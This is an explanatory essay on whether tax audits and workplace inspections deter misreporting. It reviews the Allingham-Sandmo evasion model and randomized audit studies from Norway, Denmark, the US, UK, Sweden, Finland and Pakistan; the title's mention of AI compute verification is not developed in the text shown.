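# Do periodic inspections make self-reports more honest? Audit evidence and its use for verifying AI compute

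## What does it mean to audit a self-declared quantity?

A self-declared quantity is a figure supplied by someone who has a reason to misstate it, such as the income a taxpayer declares, the wages an employer reports paying, or the emissions a factory reports. Many public authorities depend on such figures and accept most of them without checking. An audit checks a declaration against other evidence, and it is usually called an inspection when someone visits the site to do it. No authority has the resources to check everyone, so part of the case for auditing is the hope that checking a few declarations will lead many other people to report more honestly. *Tax Audits and Their Effects on Tax Compliance* (Beer, Erard and colleagues, 2025) cites a US Internal Revenue Service estimate that individual filers understated their taxes by an average of $278 billion a year between 2014 and 2016, or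 16.7% of what they owed.

A small restaurant in Oslo in 2014 has six people working but only four on the books. Every January the owner tells the Norwegian Tax Administration what she paid each employee in the past year. The tax office copies those figures into the employees' own tax returns, and an employee who does nothing accepts them. For the employee's income tax, the owner's declaration is a third-party report, meaning a record of the same payment sent in by someone else. An employee who claims to have earned less than the owner reported will almost certainly be caught.

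The owner and the employee can, however, agree on cash wages that neither reports. Bjørneby, Alstadsæter and Telle (2018) set out the incentives in *Collusive Tax Evasion by Employers and Employees*. At the 2014 rates, hiding 1,000 kroner of wages saves the employee 270 kroner of income tax and 82 of social security contributions, and saves the owner 141 in contributions. But the owner cannot deduct an undeclared wage, so she pays 270 kroner more in profit tax. If the cash comes from meals she never rang up, she avoids that extra tax and evades value-added tax as well.

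An inspector could look for the two missing people by walking in and counting heads, but unregistered workers can claim they have only just started. When Danish officials tried this in 2004, a third of the unregistered workers they met said it was their first day. Norway closed that gap in 2014 by requiring restaurants, hairdressers, car repair shops and a few similar trades to keep a daily register of everyone at work, with names and hours. An inspector who arrives unannounced can compare the register with the people in the room.

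The owner's risk of being caught depends on two probabilities. The audit probability is the chance that her restaurant gets a visit in a given year. The detection probability is the chance that a visit uncovers a misstatement if there is one. The detection probability can be low even with a diligent inspector. The inspector can spot an unlisted dishwasher only if the dishwasher is working that evening, and an owner who knew the date could have sent him home. The inspector is unlikely to notice an envelope of cash that goes to a waiter who is listed correctly in the register and whose declared pay is the minimum wage.

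### What an audit produces

An audit's most visible product is its findings, which may not measure the quantity the firm declared. On their first visits under the Oslo scheme, inspectors fined 25% of the firms, warned another 28% and accepted the remaining 47%. A first fine was about €1,000, plus €200 for each person missing from the register. These findings concern the register and not the declared payroll, and a careless owner can keep a bad register while reporting payroll honestly.

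An audit may also change what the same owner declares next year, which tax researchers call specific deterrence. It may change what other owners declare too, because they hear about the visit or know that visits happen, which is called general deterrence. "Deterrence effect" covers both changes in later declarations but not the money that the audit itself brings in.

The amount of misreporting an audit finds is a poor guide to how much it deters. In *The Deterrence Value of Tax Audit*, Best, Shah and Waseem (2021) studied random audits of firms in Pakistan that pay value-added tax. Auditors in the first round found unpaid tax at 986 of 3,482 firms, but the researchers detected no change in what audited firms declared afterwards. An inspection that finds nothing may also deter misreporting, for example by making a restaurant owner worried enough to list her dishwasher as an employee.

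### When does honesty pay?

Most economic work on the subject starts from a model that Michael Allingham and Agnar Sandmo published in 1972. In a later review, *An Evasive Topic*, Sandmo likens the taxpayer to an investor who divides money between a safe asset and a risky one. Declared income is the safe asset because the tax on it is certain. Hidden income is the risky asset because it probably escapes tax, but the authority may find it and charge a penalty.

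The arithmetic is easiest for a risk-neutral declarer, someone who cares only about the average outcome. Suppose she is deciding whether to hide income on which she owes one krone of tax. Write a for the audit probability, d for the detection probability, and k for the penalty as a multiple of the evaded tax, charged on top of the tax itself. With probability a × d the authority finds the income. She then pays the krone she owed anyway and k kroner more, so compared with honesty she has lost k. Otherwise she has gained one krone. Honesty is at least as good as hiding when the expected loss covers the expected gain:

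a × d × k ≥ 1 − a × d

which rearranges to

a × d ≥ 1/(1 + k).

Suppose the tax office audits 5% of declarers a year and an audit finds 40% of the evaded tax. Then a × d is 2%, so 1 + k must be at least 50, and the penalty must be at least 49 times the evaded tax. If instead the penalty equals the evaded tax (k = 1), a × d must be at least 50%. More audits alone cannot achieve this, because auditing everybody every year with the same 40% detection would raise a × d only to 40%. The office would still need better auditors or a penalty of 1.5 times the evaded tax.

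The 40% is only an illustration, but 5% is a realistic audit rate. Sandmo puts audit frequencies well below 10%, and Best and colleagues give about 5% a year for firms in Pakistan. Real penalties are far below 49 times the tax. According to Bjørneby and colleagues, an employee in Norway who under-reported in 2014 normally faced a penalty of 30% of the evaded tax, plus another 15% or 30% for clear intent. That puts k between 0.3 and 0.6, so a × d would have to be between 63% and 77%. Tax fraud could also bring a prison sentence of up to six years, which is hard to express as a multiple of the tax.

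Risk aversion helps the model less than one might expect. Sandmo's condition for hiding the first krone is the same however risk-averse the taxpayer is, because a very small bet carries hardly any risk. Risk aversion does affect the amount hidden. In the simple version above, a risk-neutral owner for whom evasion pays will hide everything she can, while a risk-averse one will stop short of that. Best and colleagues also get partial evasion, but by letting the detection probability rise with the amount hidden, so that every further krone endangers the kronor already hidden. This seems the more natural assumption for a restaurant, where one unlisted dishwasher is easier to overlook than an entire unlisted kitchen staff.

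The model also leaves out court disputes after discovery. As Sandmo points out, a court may reject part of the assessment, so the taxpayer does not know the penalty in advance either.

### Why are so many people honest anyway?

Taken at face value, the inequality implies that almost everyone should cheat on their taxes, which critics of the model have treated as close to a refutation. Sandmo gives several answers, some stronger than others.

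The average audit rate is a poor measure of most people's chance of being caught. Where an employer reports wages directly to the tax office, an employee who declares less is almost certain to be found out, whatever share of returns the office audits. Banks and listed companies report much capital income in the same way. Best and colleagues describe a detection probability that follows an S-shaped curve, an idea they credit to Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or unable to cheat?*. People declare income on the high part of the curve, where somebody else has a record of it, but often don't declare income on the low part, where nobody else does.

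Another answer is that taxpayers overestimate the risk. They act on the probability they believe in, and Sandmo refers to data suggesting that it may be much higher than the true one. But with a true a × d of 2% and a penalty equal to the tax, a risk-neutral owner stays honest only if she believes the chance of being caught is at least 50%, twenty-five times the true figure. Some people may believe that, but it seems unlikely for a restaurant owner who talks to other restaurant owners.

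Sandmo also adds norms to the model, as either a stigma, which the taxpayer suffers only if the fraud is discovered, or a bad conscience, which she suffers in any case. A bad conscience works like an extra tax on cheating. In the same example, hiding one krone of tax brings an expected gain of 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96 kroner, so her conscience has to be worth 96 øre for every krone evaded to keep her honest. This too is possible for some people, and if a bad conscience is combined with an exaggerated fear of audits, each can be smaller.

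The evidence favours third-party reports as the main explanation for honesty, at least for wages. Bjørneby and colleagues summarize earlier random audits as finding close to no evasion on income that third parties report. They also point out that when employer and employee tell the same false story, an auditor at a desk sees two matching figures and looks no further. Third-party reporting therefore can't keep the owner of the Oslo restaurant honest, and her declaration depends on her fear of inspection and her conscience.

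### Why would a past audit change anything?

In the basic model, an audit would not change what a taxpayer reports the next year. Beer and colleagues point out that she already knows her income, the tax rate, the audit rate and the penalty, so she learns nothing from an audit. The values of a, d and k are the same in next year's decision, and if she is risk-neutral, a fine she has already paid does not affect it. Any change in her reporting after an audit must therefore come from something outside the basic model. Either she learned something, her beliefs changed for a less sound reason, or her motives changed.

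An audit can change her estimate of each of the three numbers. It may convince her that the tax office is watching her, which raises her estimate of a. Or she may decide that a second visit so soon is unlikely, which is called the "bomb-crater effect". If the auditor missed the unlisted cook, her estimate of d falls, and if he found everything, it rises. The penalty may turn out milder than she feared. An audit can also clarify what the law requires of her, make her want to win back the money she lost, or change her attitude to paying tax at all. Beer and colleagues review theories of this kind and conclude that together they don't clearly predict whether honesty goes up or down.

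The Pakistani audits separate two of these channels. Before each random ballot, the revenue authority announced what share of firms it would draw, so every firm could know a, audited or not. Only the audited firms saw how good the auditors were, so Best and colleagues could attribute any difference between audited and unaudited firms to new beliefs about d.

How much could such learning matter? Go back to the owner who believes in a 5% audit rate and 40% detection. Suppose the inspector impresses her so much that she now puts detection at 90%. Her a × d goes from 2% to 4.5%, and the penalty needed to keep her honest falls from 49 times the tax to about 21. With a penalty equal to the tax, she goes on cheating. What could change her mind is a jump in the audit probability. In Oslo, more than half of the firms that had violated the rules got another visit. An owner who expects a return visit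 with 50% probability and detection of 90% faces an a × d of 45%, and a penalty of 1.2 times the tax would then be enough. A revised estimate of this sort involves no error or irrationality, because for a restaurant with a violation on file the audit probability really has gone up. (The all-or-nothing decision exaggerates the contrast. An owner who is risk-averse, or who thinks larger sums are easier to find, will adjust the hidden amount a little with every change in her beliefs.)

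### How do researchers measure the effect?

Tax offices tend to inspect the restaurants they suspect, so comparing inspected restaurants with uninspected ones is misleading. Comparing the same restaurants before and after an inspection is also misleading, because restaurants grow, shrink and close for many other reasons. Random assignment solves both problems, because when the tax office picks restaurants by lot, the two groups differ, apart from chance, only in whether they were selected for inspection.

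The tax office in Oslo sorted 2,462 firms into twelve strata by trade, size and suspected risk. It drew 923 of them for inspection, taking a larger share from the strata it considered riskier, and kept the other 1,539 as a control group. Bjørneby and colleagues excluded the largest tenth of firms and some others, then compared the wages that the remaining 2,117 declared. From 2012 to 2014, average declared wages rose from 400,000 to 670,000 kroner in the group drawn for inspection and from 410,000 to 580,000 in the control group. The first group's increase was therefore about 100,000 kroner larger, which puts its declared wages an estimated 18% above what they would otherwise have been. Without a control group, the whole increase of 270,000 kroner would have been attributed to the inspections. The standard error is half the size of the estimate, so the true effect could be close to nothing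 or nearly twice as large.

That 18% is an intention-to-treat effect, which compares firms by what the lottery assigned them, whether or not they were inspected. Only 48% of the firms drawn for inspection got one, partly because some had closed or moved and others turned out to be in a different trade. Inspectors also followed up tips and visited 3% of the control group. Dropping the firms that inspectors never reached would bias the comparison, because nobody can identify the matching firms in the control group.

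The effect on the firms that inspectors actually visited is the difference in wages divided by the difference in visits. For Oslo as a whole this gives 100,000 / 0.45, or about 220,000 kroner per visited firm. The published estimate is 420,000 kroner, a 77% rise in wages. It is much higher because Bjørneby and colleagues divide within each stratum before averaging, and some strata had hardly any visits. In one stratum of 482 firms, the shares they report imply about three visits among the firms drawn. They acknowledge that the 77% is imprecise. The 18% is the safer figure, and it is also the one a tax office needs when it considers ordering another round of inspections and expects half of them not to take place.

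Random assignment within one city can hide some of the effect of inspections. If owners in the control group hear about the inspections and start declaring more, the gap between the groups shrinks, and successful general deterrence can look like failed specific deterrence. Bjørneby and colleagues cannot rule this out for Oslo, where the new register rule was also in the news. The Danish experiment by Kleven and colleagues offers a way to study the effect of expecting an audit separately. The tax authority audited a random half of more than 40,000 income tax filers and deliberately did not audit the rest. A year later, it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen filers in both halves. A letter can raise the audit probability that a filer expects without teaching him what auditors can find.

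Most audits are not random, so researchers who study them have to build a comparison group. Beer and colleagues used the tax returns of about 380,000 self-employed Americans, some 17,000 of whom had their 2014 return audited. They reweighted the unaudited taxpayers until the two groups matched on more than 200 variables, including the risk score that the tax agency uses to choose whom to audit. Then they compared changes in reported tax, so that any fixed difference between the groups would cancel out. They could also test the matching, because some audits began only after the taxpayer had filed the following year's return. Those audits could not have affected that return, so a difference between the groups there would mean the matching had failed. Even good matching covers only what is in the data, so it cannot account for, say, a phone call from a former employee that led an examiner to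 open a case.

### A higher declaration is not always a more accurate one

All of these methods measure what people declare, so they can't show whether the declaration has come closer to the truth. Suppose the Oslo restaurant declares 600,000 kroner a year in wages, then raises its declaration by 18% to 708,000. If it really pays 1,000,000, it is still hiding 292,000, but the same rise would make the declaration completely honest if the true wage bill were 708,000.

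An audit can also change the true amount. An owner whose inspector noticed illegally low pay may raise wages, and her declaration then rises with no change in her honesty. Another may let her undeclared workers go, which makes her declaration accurate without raising it. A third may close down, which looks in the data like a fall in reporting. A nervous taxpayer may even give up legal deductions, which makes the declaration higher but less accurate. Bjørneby and colleagues consider several such possibilities and argue that most of the change in Oslo was honest reporting, because the number of declared employees rose by 22%, more than declared wages did. That is consistent with owners putting previously unlisted people on the books. The inference is reasonable, but both figures are themselves declared.

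Best and colleagues define the deterrence value of an audit as the proportional change in evasion that it causes, which is the right quantity to measure. Calculating it requires knowing the hidden amount before and after the audit. The audit itself provides an estimate of the amount before. Estimating the amount after would require later checking a random sample of both audited and unaudited firms, using a method that can detect what the owners are hiding.

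The repeat inspections in Oslo come close to this, but the inspectors chose which firms to revisit. Among the firms that passed the first inspection, 20% received a fine on the second. Those owners may have grown careless in between, or the first inspector may have missed something. Bjørneby and colleagues cannot tell which. Any estimate of evasion based on audits has the same uncertainty, because it counts only what auditors found, so the true amount is at least that large.

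## Do people and firms report more after an audit?

In studies that follow taxpayers for several years, audited taxpayers usually go on to declare more income, or claim smaller deductions, than comparable taxpayers who were not audited. The gap often lasts three to six years. Exceptions include the Pakistani firms that Best and colleagues studied, and even where reported income rises on average, many taxpayers do not respond at all. Declared wages hardly change. Most of the response comes from people whose returns the auditors corrected, and some evidence suggests that these people had more often misunderstood the rules than set out to cheat.

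### Random audits of personal income

The Danish tax authority audited half of a group of filers, and Kleven and colleagues compared what the two halves declared afterwards. Mazzolini, Pagani and Santoro (2021), in *The deterrence effect of real-world operational tax audits on self-employed taxpayers*, describe the result as a quite modest rise in total net income, all of it in self-reported income. Declared wages had little room to rise because employers had already reported them.

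In *Once Bitten, Twice Shy?*, DeBacker, Heim and colleagues (2018) found a similar split in the United States. Mazzolini and colleagues report that the study found an audit raised reported wages by an average of 0.4% over the next three years and reported self-employment income by 7.5%. For someone earning $50,000, that is $200 a year on wages or $3,750 on self-employment income.

The largest figure comes from Britain. In the 2019 version of *The Dynamic Effects of Tax Audits*, Advani, Elming and Shaw estimated that a random audit raised the tax people reported owing, and that the increase had reached 26% four years later. In *The effect of tax audits on Swedish small and medium-sized firms' compliance*, Angelov (2019) reports that the British effect lasted at least five years and came from taxpayers whom the auditors had found non-compliant. Advani, Elming and Shaw attribute the persistence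 to what the tax authority learns. Once an auditor has established what a landlord receives in rent, for example, a much lower figure the next year will stand out. The landlord is now actually more likely to be caught under-reporting, so he has good reason to declare more even if the audit did not frighten him.

Studies of random audits may still understate how much an ordinary audit changes people's expectations of being audited again. Mazzolini and colleagues point out that taxpayers in the British and American programmes generally knew that the tax authority had selected them at random for research. They would therefore have learned little about their chance of another audit, whereas people who think the authority suspects them may expect another one soon. The Danish experiment avoided this problem.

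### A correction without a fine

An audit that finds misreporting usually brings both a correction and a penalty, so it is hard to tell which one the taxpayer responds to. In *Do Audits Improve Future Tax Compliance in the Absence of Penalties?*, Hebous, Jia and colleagues (2023) studied a case in which taxpayers were corrected but faced almost no penalties.

Norwegians complete one line of their pre-filled tax returns themselves, "Other deductions", which covers items such as management fees on investments, home-office expenses and gifts to charity. For the years 2009 to 2011, the tax office audited everyone who claimed more than 50,000 kroner on that line and about a tenth, chosen at random, of those who claimed between 5,000 and 50,000. In a 2020 version of their study, Hebous and colleagues used the random audits as an experiment, comparing 3,476 audited taxpayers with 26,775 unaudited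 ones in the same range.

Auditors found that about 36% of the people they checked had misreported their deductions. These people paid the ordinary tax on the deductions they lost, 2,800 kroner for every 10,000 kroner disallowed. Fewer than 1% of those audited also had to pay a penalty.

In the first year after the audit, the non-compliant group's claims were lower than they would otherwise have been, by 12% of the average claim in the audit year. By the fifth year the difference was 5%. In the published version, the improvement lasts six years. Taxpayers whose claims the auditors had accepted showed no significant change in either direction. This is evidence against a bomb-crater effect among them, but some had sent in full documentation from the start and never knew they had been audited.

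Nobody knows which of the unaudited would have failed an audit, so the lottery alone cannot establish the result for the non-compliant group. Hebous and colleagues therefore compared those who failed with all of the unaudited, which is valid only if both groups' claims would have followed the same trend without the audits. They checked the trends before the audits, calculated bounds under a weaker assumption and tried a matched comparison, and the results were similar each time.

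Ordinary deterrence does not easily explain why anyone would change their behaviour when the only consequence is paying what they owed. With no penalty, the basic model predicts honesty only if detection is certain, because an evader who expects no fine loses nothing by trying again, however often he expects an audit.

Hebous and colleagues argue that learning is part of the answer, based on who failed the audit. The non-compliant were 43 years old on average, against 52 for the compliant, and their gross income was about 620,000 kroner, against 860,000. Fewer were self-employed (14% against 25%), and they were about twice as likely to be temporary migrant workers. Outside the audit year, they claimed less on this line than the compliant did. They look more like people who were unsure of the rules than practised evaders, and the rules on this line do leave room for doubt.

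They do not rule out deterrence. The published version describes the findings as consistent with deterrence, which it attributes mainly to taxpayers being caught in wrongdoing. That seems plausible, because Norwegian law penalizes deliberate evasion, and a person who repeats a claim the office has already rejected can no longer plead ignorance. The fading from 12% to 5% may also fit fear slightly better than learning, since people tend to remember a rule once it has cost them money. But the gap would also shrink if unaudited taxpayers gradually dropped their own mistaken claims, so the fading is weak evidence either way.

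Hebous and colleagues observe that for a tax office interested in revenue, it hardly matters why people report more after an audit. The reason matters more for judging honesty, because someone who misread a rule wasn't being dishonest. It also matters for choosing a remedy, since a clearer form might have taught the same rule without an audit.

### Mistakes and deliberate evasion

*Dynamic effects of tax audits and the role of intentions* (Christiansen, 2024) has more direct evidence on motive. It uses a random audit programme covering more than 17,000 tax returns of self-employed people in Denmark. The auditors also recorded how willing to comply each taxpayer seemed, which let Christiansen separate people who had made mistakes, through inattention or misunderstanding, from people who had evaded tax on purpose.

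The people who had made mistakes reported more accurately afterwards, and over five years their extra tax came to 340% of what the audits had uncovered. Suppose a plumber underpays 10,000 kroner a year because he misreads a rule about his van, and an audit of one year's return finds the error. If he applies the rule correctly from then on, he pays 50,000 kroner more over the next five years, or 500% of what the audit found. If the whole group's errors would also have recurred every year, 340% means that the group corrected about two-thirds of them.

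The deliberate evaders did not report more after an audit, and the tax authority recovered little of the tax it had assessed on them. According to Christiansen, tax offices normally target these people because auditing them uncovers large sums. He calculates that choosing people for their expected later response would bring in 87% more revenue than choosing them for what an audit is likely to uncover. He also suggests personal guidance as a cheaper way to prevent the mistakes.

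This supports the learning explanation in Norway, but the labels depend on the auditors' judgment of intent. A friendly taxpayer with tidy papers is more likely to get the benefit of the doubt than a rude one, and the same traits may make him more likely to follow the rules the next year. A skilled evader could also pass for someone who had made a mistake. The finding that deliberate evaders ignore audits therefore applies only to those an auditor could recognize, who may be unusually brazen.

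### Swedish companies and sole proprietors

The Swedish Tax Agency audits small and medium-sized firms at random to estimate how much tax goes unpaid. Angelov compared the tax finally paid by 1,697 of these firms, audited for the tax years 2014 to 2016, with that of unaudited firms. One year after the audit, the audited firms paid about 62,000 kronor more than they otherwise would have, or roughly 18% of their average tax in the audit year. The estimates for the second and third years were 73,000 and 108,000 kronor, though the third-year estimate uses audits from only one of the three tax years.

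The 18% estimate is uncertain. It is based on an average in kronor, which a few big companies strongly influence, and leaving out the companies with the highest wage bills roughly halves the effect. When Angelov estimated the percentage change directly, he got 13%, which was not statistically significant. About a tenth of the firms originally selected for audit were never audited, and counting them as audited lowers the first-year estimate to 54,000 kronor.

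The increase came from limited companies. For sole proprietors, tax rose in the year of the audit, when the auditors' corrections took effect, but Angelov found no significant change afterwards. Only 481 of them were audited, against 1,216 companies, so the estimates are imprecise. He doubts that imprecision fully explains the result, because the estimate for the second year is close to zero. The result is hard to reconcile with the American figures, in which the self-employed responded far more than wage earners.

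One possible reason is who keeps the books. Since 2010, small Swedish companies have not had to employ a private auditor, and many don't. Among companies that had one before the tax audit, tax rose by about 111,000 kronor in the following year, while companies without one showed no increase. An auditor who reads the tax agency's findings may carry the corrections into the next year's accounts, but companies that choose to pay for an auditor may also already care more about correct accounts. Angelov could not separate these explanations.

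### When the tax office chooses whom to audit

In ordinary audits, which tax offices call operational audits, a return often looks suspicious because the year was unusual, and the next year would have been more normal even without an audit.

Løyland, Raaum and colleagues (2019), in *Compliance effects of risk-based tax audits*, show how large this problem can be. They followed Norwegians, excluding the self-employed, who had themselves entered large deductions on their 2013 tax returns. Those not selected for the random audit claimed an average of 49,091 kroner that year, 36,267 the next and 29,615 the year after. If the tax office had audited all of them and compared their claims before and after, the audits would have seemed to cut claims by 40% in two years, even if they had no effect. For income, the distortion usually arises because declared income recovers by itself after a bad year.

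Løyland and colleagues got around this in two ways. In 2013 the Norwegian tax office audited a random sample of 15,000 people from a population of about 310,000 with high deductions, using desk audits conducted by letter. Auditors corrected about a fifth of the returns. On average, audited people claimed over 2,000 kroner less in deductions than unaudited people in each of the next two years, and just over 1,000 less in each of the two years after that. The four-year reduction totaled 6,707 kroner. Including spouses' claims raised it to 7,786, so couples were not simply moving deductions from one spouse's return to the other's.

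The office then used the results to build a model that gives each taxpayer a risk score. For 2014 it audited everyone above a cut-off, about 6,500 people. Taxpayers just above and just below the cut-off were nearly identical, and none of them could know their own score, so comparing them is much like comparing people who were randomly selected for audit with people who were not. In the first year, those just above the cut-off claimed about 10,900 kroner less than those just below it. The difference was 6,800 kroner in the second year and 3,700 in the third, when it was no longer statistically significant. The three-year total of roughly 21,000 kroner is close to the 18,000 over four years that the random audits produced among people with the highest scores. Løyland and colleagues thus found that the two kinds of audit had similar effects when they compared similar people.

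Mazzolini and colleagues had no lottery or cut-off to use in Italy, so they matched audited self-employed people and sole proprietors with unaudited ones and compared the changes in their reported income. They found a positive and lasting effect, except where the revenue agency had claimed extra tax and then cancelled the claim after recognizing that it was wrong. If a general sense of being watched were enough to raise reporting, those taxpayers should have responded too. Their lack of response is also some evidence that the effect wasn't just income recovering after a bad year, since that recovery should have shown up among them as well, unless the agency had picked them for quite different reasons. Løyland and colleagues, discussing an earlier version of the study, remain concerned that matching can mislead when a temporary dip in income leads to the audit.

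*How Do Firms Respond to Risk-based Tax Audits?* (Harju, Kotakorpi and colleagues, 2024) is a larger study, from Finland. It sorts firms into narrow groups by revenue, recent change in revenue, profit, assets, industry, age and legal form, and compares audited with unaudited firms in the same group. The comparison covers 19,425 of 42,510 audited firms, mostly small and medium-sized, because the largest had no unaudited counterparts. The profits of audited and unaudited firms had moved together for four years before the audit. Afterwards the audited firms reported 12% more profit, about €2,000 a year per firm, and the difference persisted through a five-year follow-up.

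Reported revenue rose by 4.5%, labour costs by 6.1% and the number of employees by 2.8%, while other variable costs showed no clear change. Harju and colleagues think that some firms had been hiding both sales and staff, perhaps to look too small to be worth auditing. They doubt that learning explains the rise in profit, because honest mistakes should be as likely to overstate profit as to understate it. This argument is weaker for the Norwegian deductions, because auditors there can do little except accept a claim or cut it.

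Firms in which the auditors found unpaid tax raised their reported profits by about 17%, against 6.5% for firms they cleared. It is unclear why the cleared firms reported more. Perhaps the auditors missed something and the owners did not want to risk being caught later. Or perhaps the tax office knows things about firms that the matching does not capture, in which case part of the 17% is not an effect of the audit either. Value added, a measure closer to sales, rose about equally in both groups, which favours the second explanation. Harju and colleagues do not claim that their estimates are strictly causal.

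The Finnish effect, if it is real, is hard to reconcile with Christiansen's. Auditors found shadow-economy activity in 29% of the matched Finnish firms, which means many of the owners had not simply misread a form. Owners who had merely made mistakes may account for most of the Finnish response, or it may be harder for companies with employees and accounts to return to old habits than for a self-employed person dealing in cash. The two studies don't show which explanation is right. Some of the worst offenders also left the sample. Audits raised the share of firms forced to close through bankruptcy proceedings by 1.8 percentage points, from a base of 4.6%, and the whole increase was among firms that owed tax.

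### Later revenue compared with what an audit collects

Boning, Hendren and colleagues (2025), in *A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution*, estimate that an extra dollar spent auditing Americans in the top tenth of incomes yields more than $12 in revenue, and a dollar spent auditing those with below-median incomes yields $5. Using randomly selected audits, they found that an audit raises the same person's later tax payments by at least three times what it collects at first. At least three-quarters of the revenue therefore comes in after the audit, so a tax office that judges audits by their immediate findings will do too few.

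In Norway the ratio was smaller. The random audits in 2013 immediately cut deductions by about 4,500 kroner per person, beyond the corrections from ordinary checks, and by 6,707 over the next four years. Even so, Løyland and colleagues calculate that letters to people with risk scores as low as 0.2 would pay for themselves, while the tax office was using a cut-off above 0.75.

The Finnish audits look much less productive by this measure. Harju and colleagues put later revenue at €9,000 per firm over five years, or 38% of the €24,000 that the audit itself uncovered. The average audit covered about a year and a half of returns, so if all of the missing tax had recurred every year and the audit had stopped it completely, later revenue would have been over 300% of the amount uncovered. The firms may have gone back to hiding most of the missing tax, or much of what the auditors found may have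 been a one-off. The 38% is on the low side because it leaves out some taxes and any extra tax paid by owners and employees.

| Study | Whom the tax office audited | Change afterwards | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kleven and colleagues | Danish income tax filers, at random | Modest rise in net income, all of it self-reported | Next year's return |
| DeBacker and colleagues | US taxpayers, at random | Wages up 0.4%, self-employment income up 7.5% | Average over three years |
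| Advani and colleagues | UK taxpayers, at random | Reported tax up 26% in the fourth year | At least five years |
| Hebous and colleagues | Norwegians with a mid-sized claim on one line, at random | Claims of those corrected down 12% at first, 5% in year five | Six years |
| Løyland and colleagues | Norwegians with high deductions, at random | Claims down 6,707 kroner in total | At least four years |
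| Løyland and colleagues | Norwegians just above a risk-score cut-off | Claims down about 21,000 kroner in total | Two years, third uncertain |
| Christiansen | Danish self-employed, at random | After mistakes, extra tax of 340% of the sum uncovered; after deliberate evasion, none | Total over five years |
| Angelov | Swedish small and medium-sized firms, at random | Tax up about 18% in year one; no later effect for sole proprietors | At least three years |
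| Mazzolini and colleagues | Italian self-employed, operational | Reported income up, unless the agency assessed nothing extra | Lasting |
| Harju and colleagues | Finnish firms, operational | Profits up 12% | At least five years |
| Boning and colleagues | US taxpayers, at random | Later revenue at least three times the initial sum | Total over later years |

These effects cannot be meaningfully averaged because the percentages measure different things. The Norwegian 12% is a share of one deduction, while the British 26% is a share of all the tax a person reports owing. On a typical Norwegian claim of 23,000 kroner, 12% is about 2,800 kroner, worth under 800 kroner in tax. The Norwegian figure also covers only people whom the auditors corrected. Averaged over everyone audited, most of whom did not change their reporting, the effect would be about 4%, which is the figure comparable to the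 Danish and American ones.

The audits also differed, from a letter asking for receipts to a four-month examination of a company's accounts. It is also hard to compare how long the effects lasted. The Swedish figure is "at least three years" because Angelov's data stopped in 2017.

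## What do inspections achieve in cash trades?

A cash sale to a private customer usually leaves no record outside the business, so an auditor has little to compare the owner's figures with. In Danish audits, Kleven and colleagues found an evasion rate of 0.3% on income that third parties had reported, compared with 37% on income that people reported themselves. The 0.3% is probably too low, because the Danish auditors worked at their desks, and Bjørneby and colleagues point out that desk audits mostly miss wages from the informal economy.

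An owner who hides sales can keep two sets of books, a true one for herself and a false one for the tax office. This is easiest in a business that makes many small sales to private customers, who often pay in cash and seldom ask for a receipt. She can then use the hidden takings to pay for undeclared work. Paying those wages from the firm's bank account would leave a trail for an auditor.

### Why employer and worker keep quiet

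Norwegian wage reporting catches a worker who under-reports alone and makes it hard for an employer to cheat alone. If an employer withholds tax from a worker's pay and keeps the money, the worker may have to pay the tax himself unless he can produce a wage slip. So he has good reason to check what the employer reported.

The system fails when the employer and the worker agree, even tacitly, to hide pay. The worker only has to leave his pre-filled return uncorrected. Bjørneby and colleagues mention that some unskilled or illicit workers may see no alternative to undeclared pay except leaving the country.

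Everyone who knows about the arrangement could report it. If each worker independently has a 5% chance of doing so in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 19% with four workers (1 − 0.95⁴) and 87% with forty. Collusion should therefore be most common in very small firms, especially where the workers are relatives of the owner.

Harsher penalties may not break up such arrangements. Bjørneby and colleagues cite a theoretical paper by Boadway, Marceau and Mongrain (2002) in which higher penalties can sustain collusion because anyone who breaks it has more to lose. A waiter who has taken cash for three years would expose himself as well as his employer by coming forward. If the argument is right, a tax office that wants workers to report these arrangements should be lenient with those who do.

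### What the Oslo visits changed

The staff-register rule covers trades that the tax authority considered good places to hide income, and their fixed premises let an inspector walk in. During 2014 and the first half of 2015, inspectors worked through the 923 firms drawn in Oslo, without warning the owners or telling them that they were part of an experiment. Inspected owners could therefore reasonably think that the tax office suspected them, whereas the British and American taxpayers generally knew they had been picked at random.

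The 22% estimate comes from the 2018 working paper and is based on the average number of declared employees, which rose from 3.4 to 6.2 in the drawn group and from 3.4 to 5.1 in the control group. The journal version, *Limits to third-party reporting* (2021), also gives the 18% rise in declared wages.

The newly declared employees suggest that owners had been leaving some workers off the books, but the figures are also consistent with continued evasion. Dividing the extra wages by the extra employees gives about 89,000 kroner a year for each additional worker, compared with an average declared wage of about 114,000 kroner in the control group. Both numbers are low because the count includes anyone a firm paid at any time in the year, so many of the additional workers may be part-timers or people who stayed for a month or two. Others may be full-time workers whose employer now declares half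 of their pay and pays the rest in undeclared cash.

It is not obvious why checking a staff register should change the payroll declaration. A first fine for leaving one person off the register was roughly 10,000 kroner. Declaring another 100,000 kroner of wages costs the owner and her workers about 22,000 kroner a year in combined tax, if the firm reports its sales honestly. An owner who feared only the fine could have avoided it more cheaply by listing everyone in the register and leaving the payroll declaration unchanged.

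Bjørneby and colleagues suspect that owners were more afraid that a visit might lead to a fuller audit, which could uncover undeclared work and hidden sales. The register would make such an audit more dangerous, because the auditor could detect a false payroll by comparing it with the names and hours in an honest register. This seems the best explanation of the result, although the researchers had no information on how often the tax office followed a visit with a fuller audit.

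The estimated percentage rise in wages was largest among firms with the fewest employees, as expected from the argument about whistle-blowers. The differences between the size groups are not statistically significant, so this is only mild support for that argument.

The wage data end in 2014, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the firms kept up their better reporting. About 7% of the inspected firms in the drawn group had their visit after the deadline for correcting the 2014 declarations, which would make the measured effect slightly too small.

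### Missed visits and repeat visits

Inspectors reached about half of the firms drawn for inspection, though this estimate depends partly on judgment. The tax office had no inspection report for 39% of the drawn firms. For another 23%, it had a report without an outcome, so the researchers had to work out from the inspectors' notes whether a visit had taken place.

For the firms that inspectors visited, the estimated rise was 77% in wages and 84% in the number of employees. If visits had no effect, chance would produce estimates this far from zero about one time in ten, so neither figure deserves much weight. More inspectors would not have changed what the closed or relocated firms declared.

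Inspectors visited about half of the firms a second time. They fined 20% of the firms that had passed the first visit and 30% of those they had fined, even though a further offence within twelve months carried double the penalty. If the first visit had separated honest owners from dishonest ones, we would expect a larger gap. Perhaps most of the fined owners had learned to keep the register properly. But inspectors chose which firms to revisit, and they may have returned to firms that passed only when something had seemed wrong. Either way, passing an inspection on one evening is weak evidence of how a firm behaves during the rest of the year.

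### Are visits worth more than letters?

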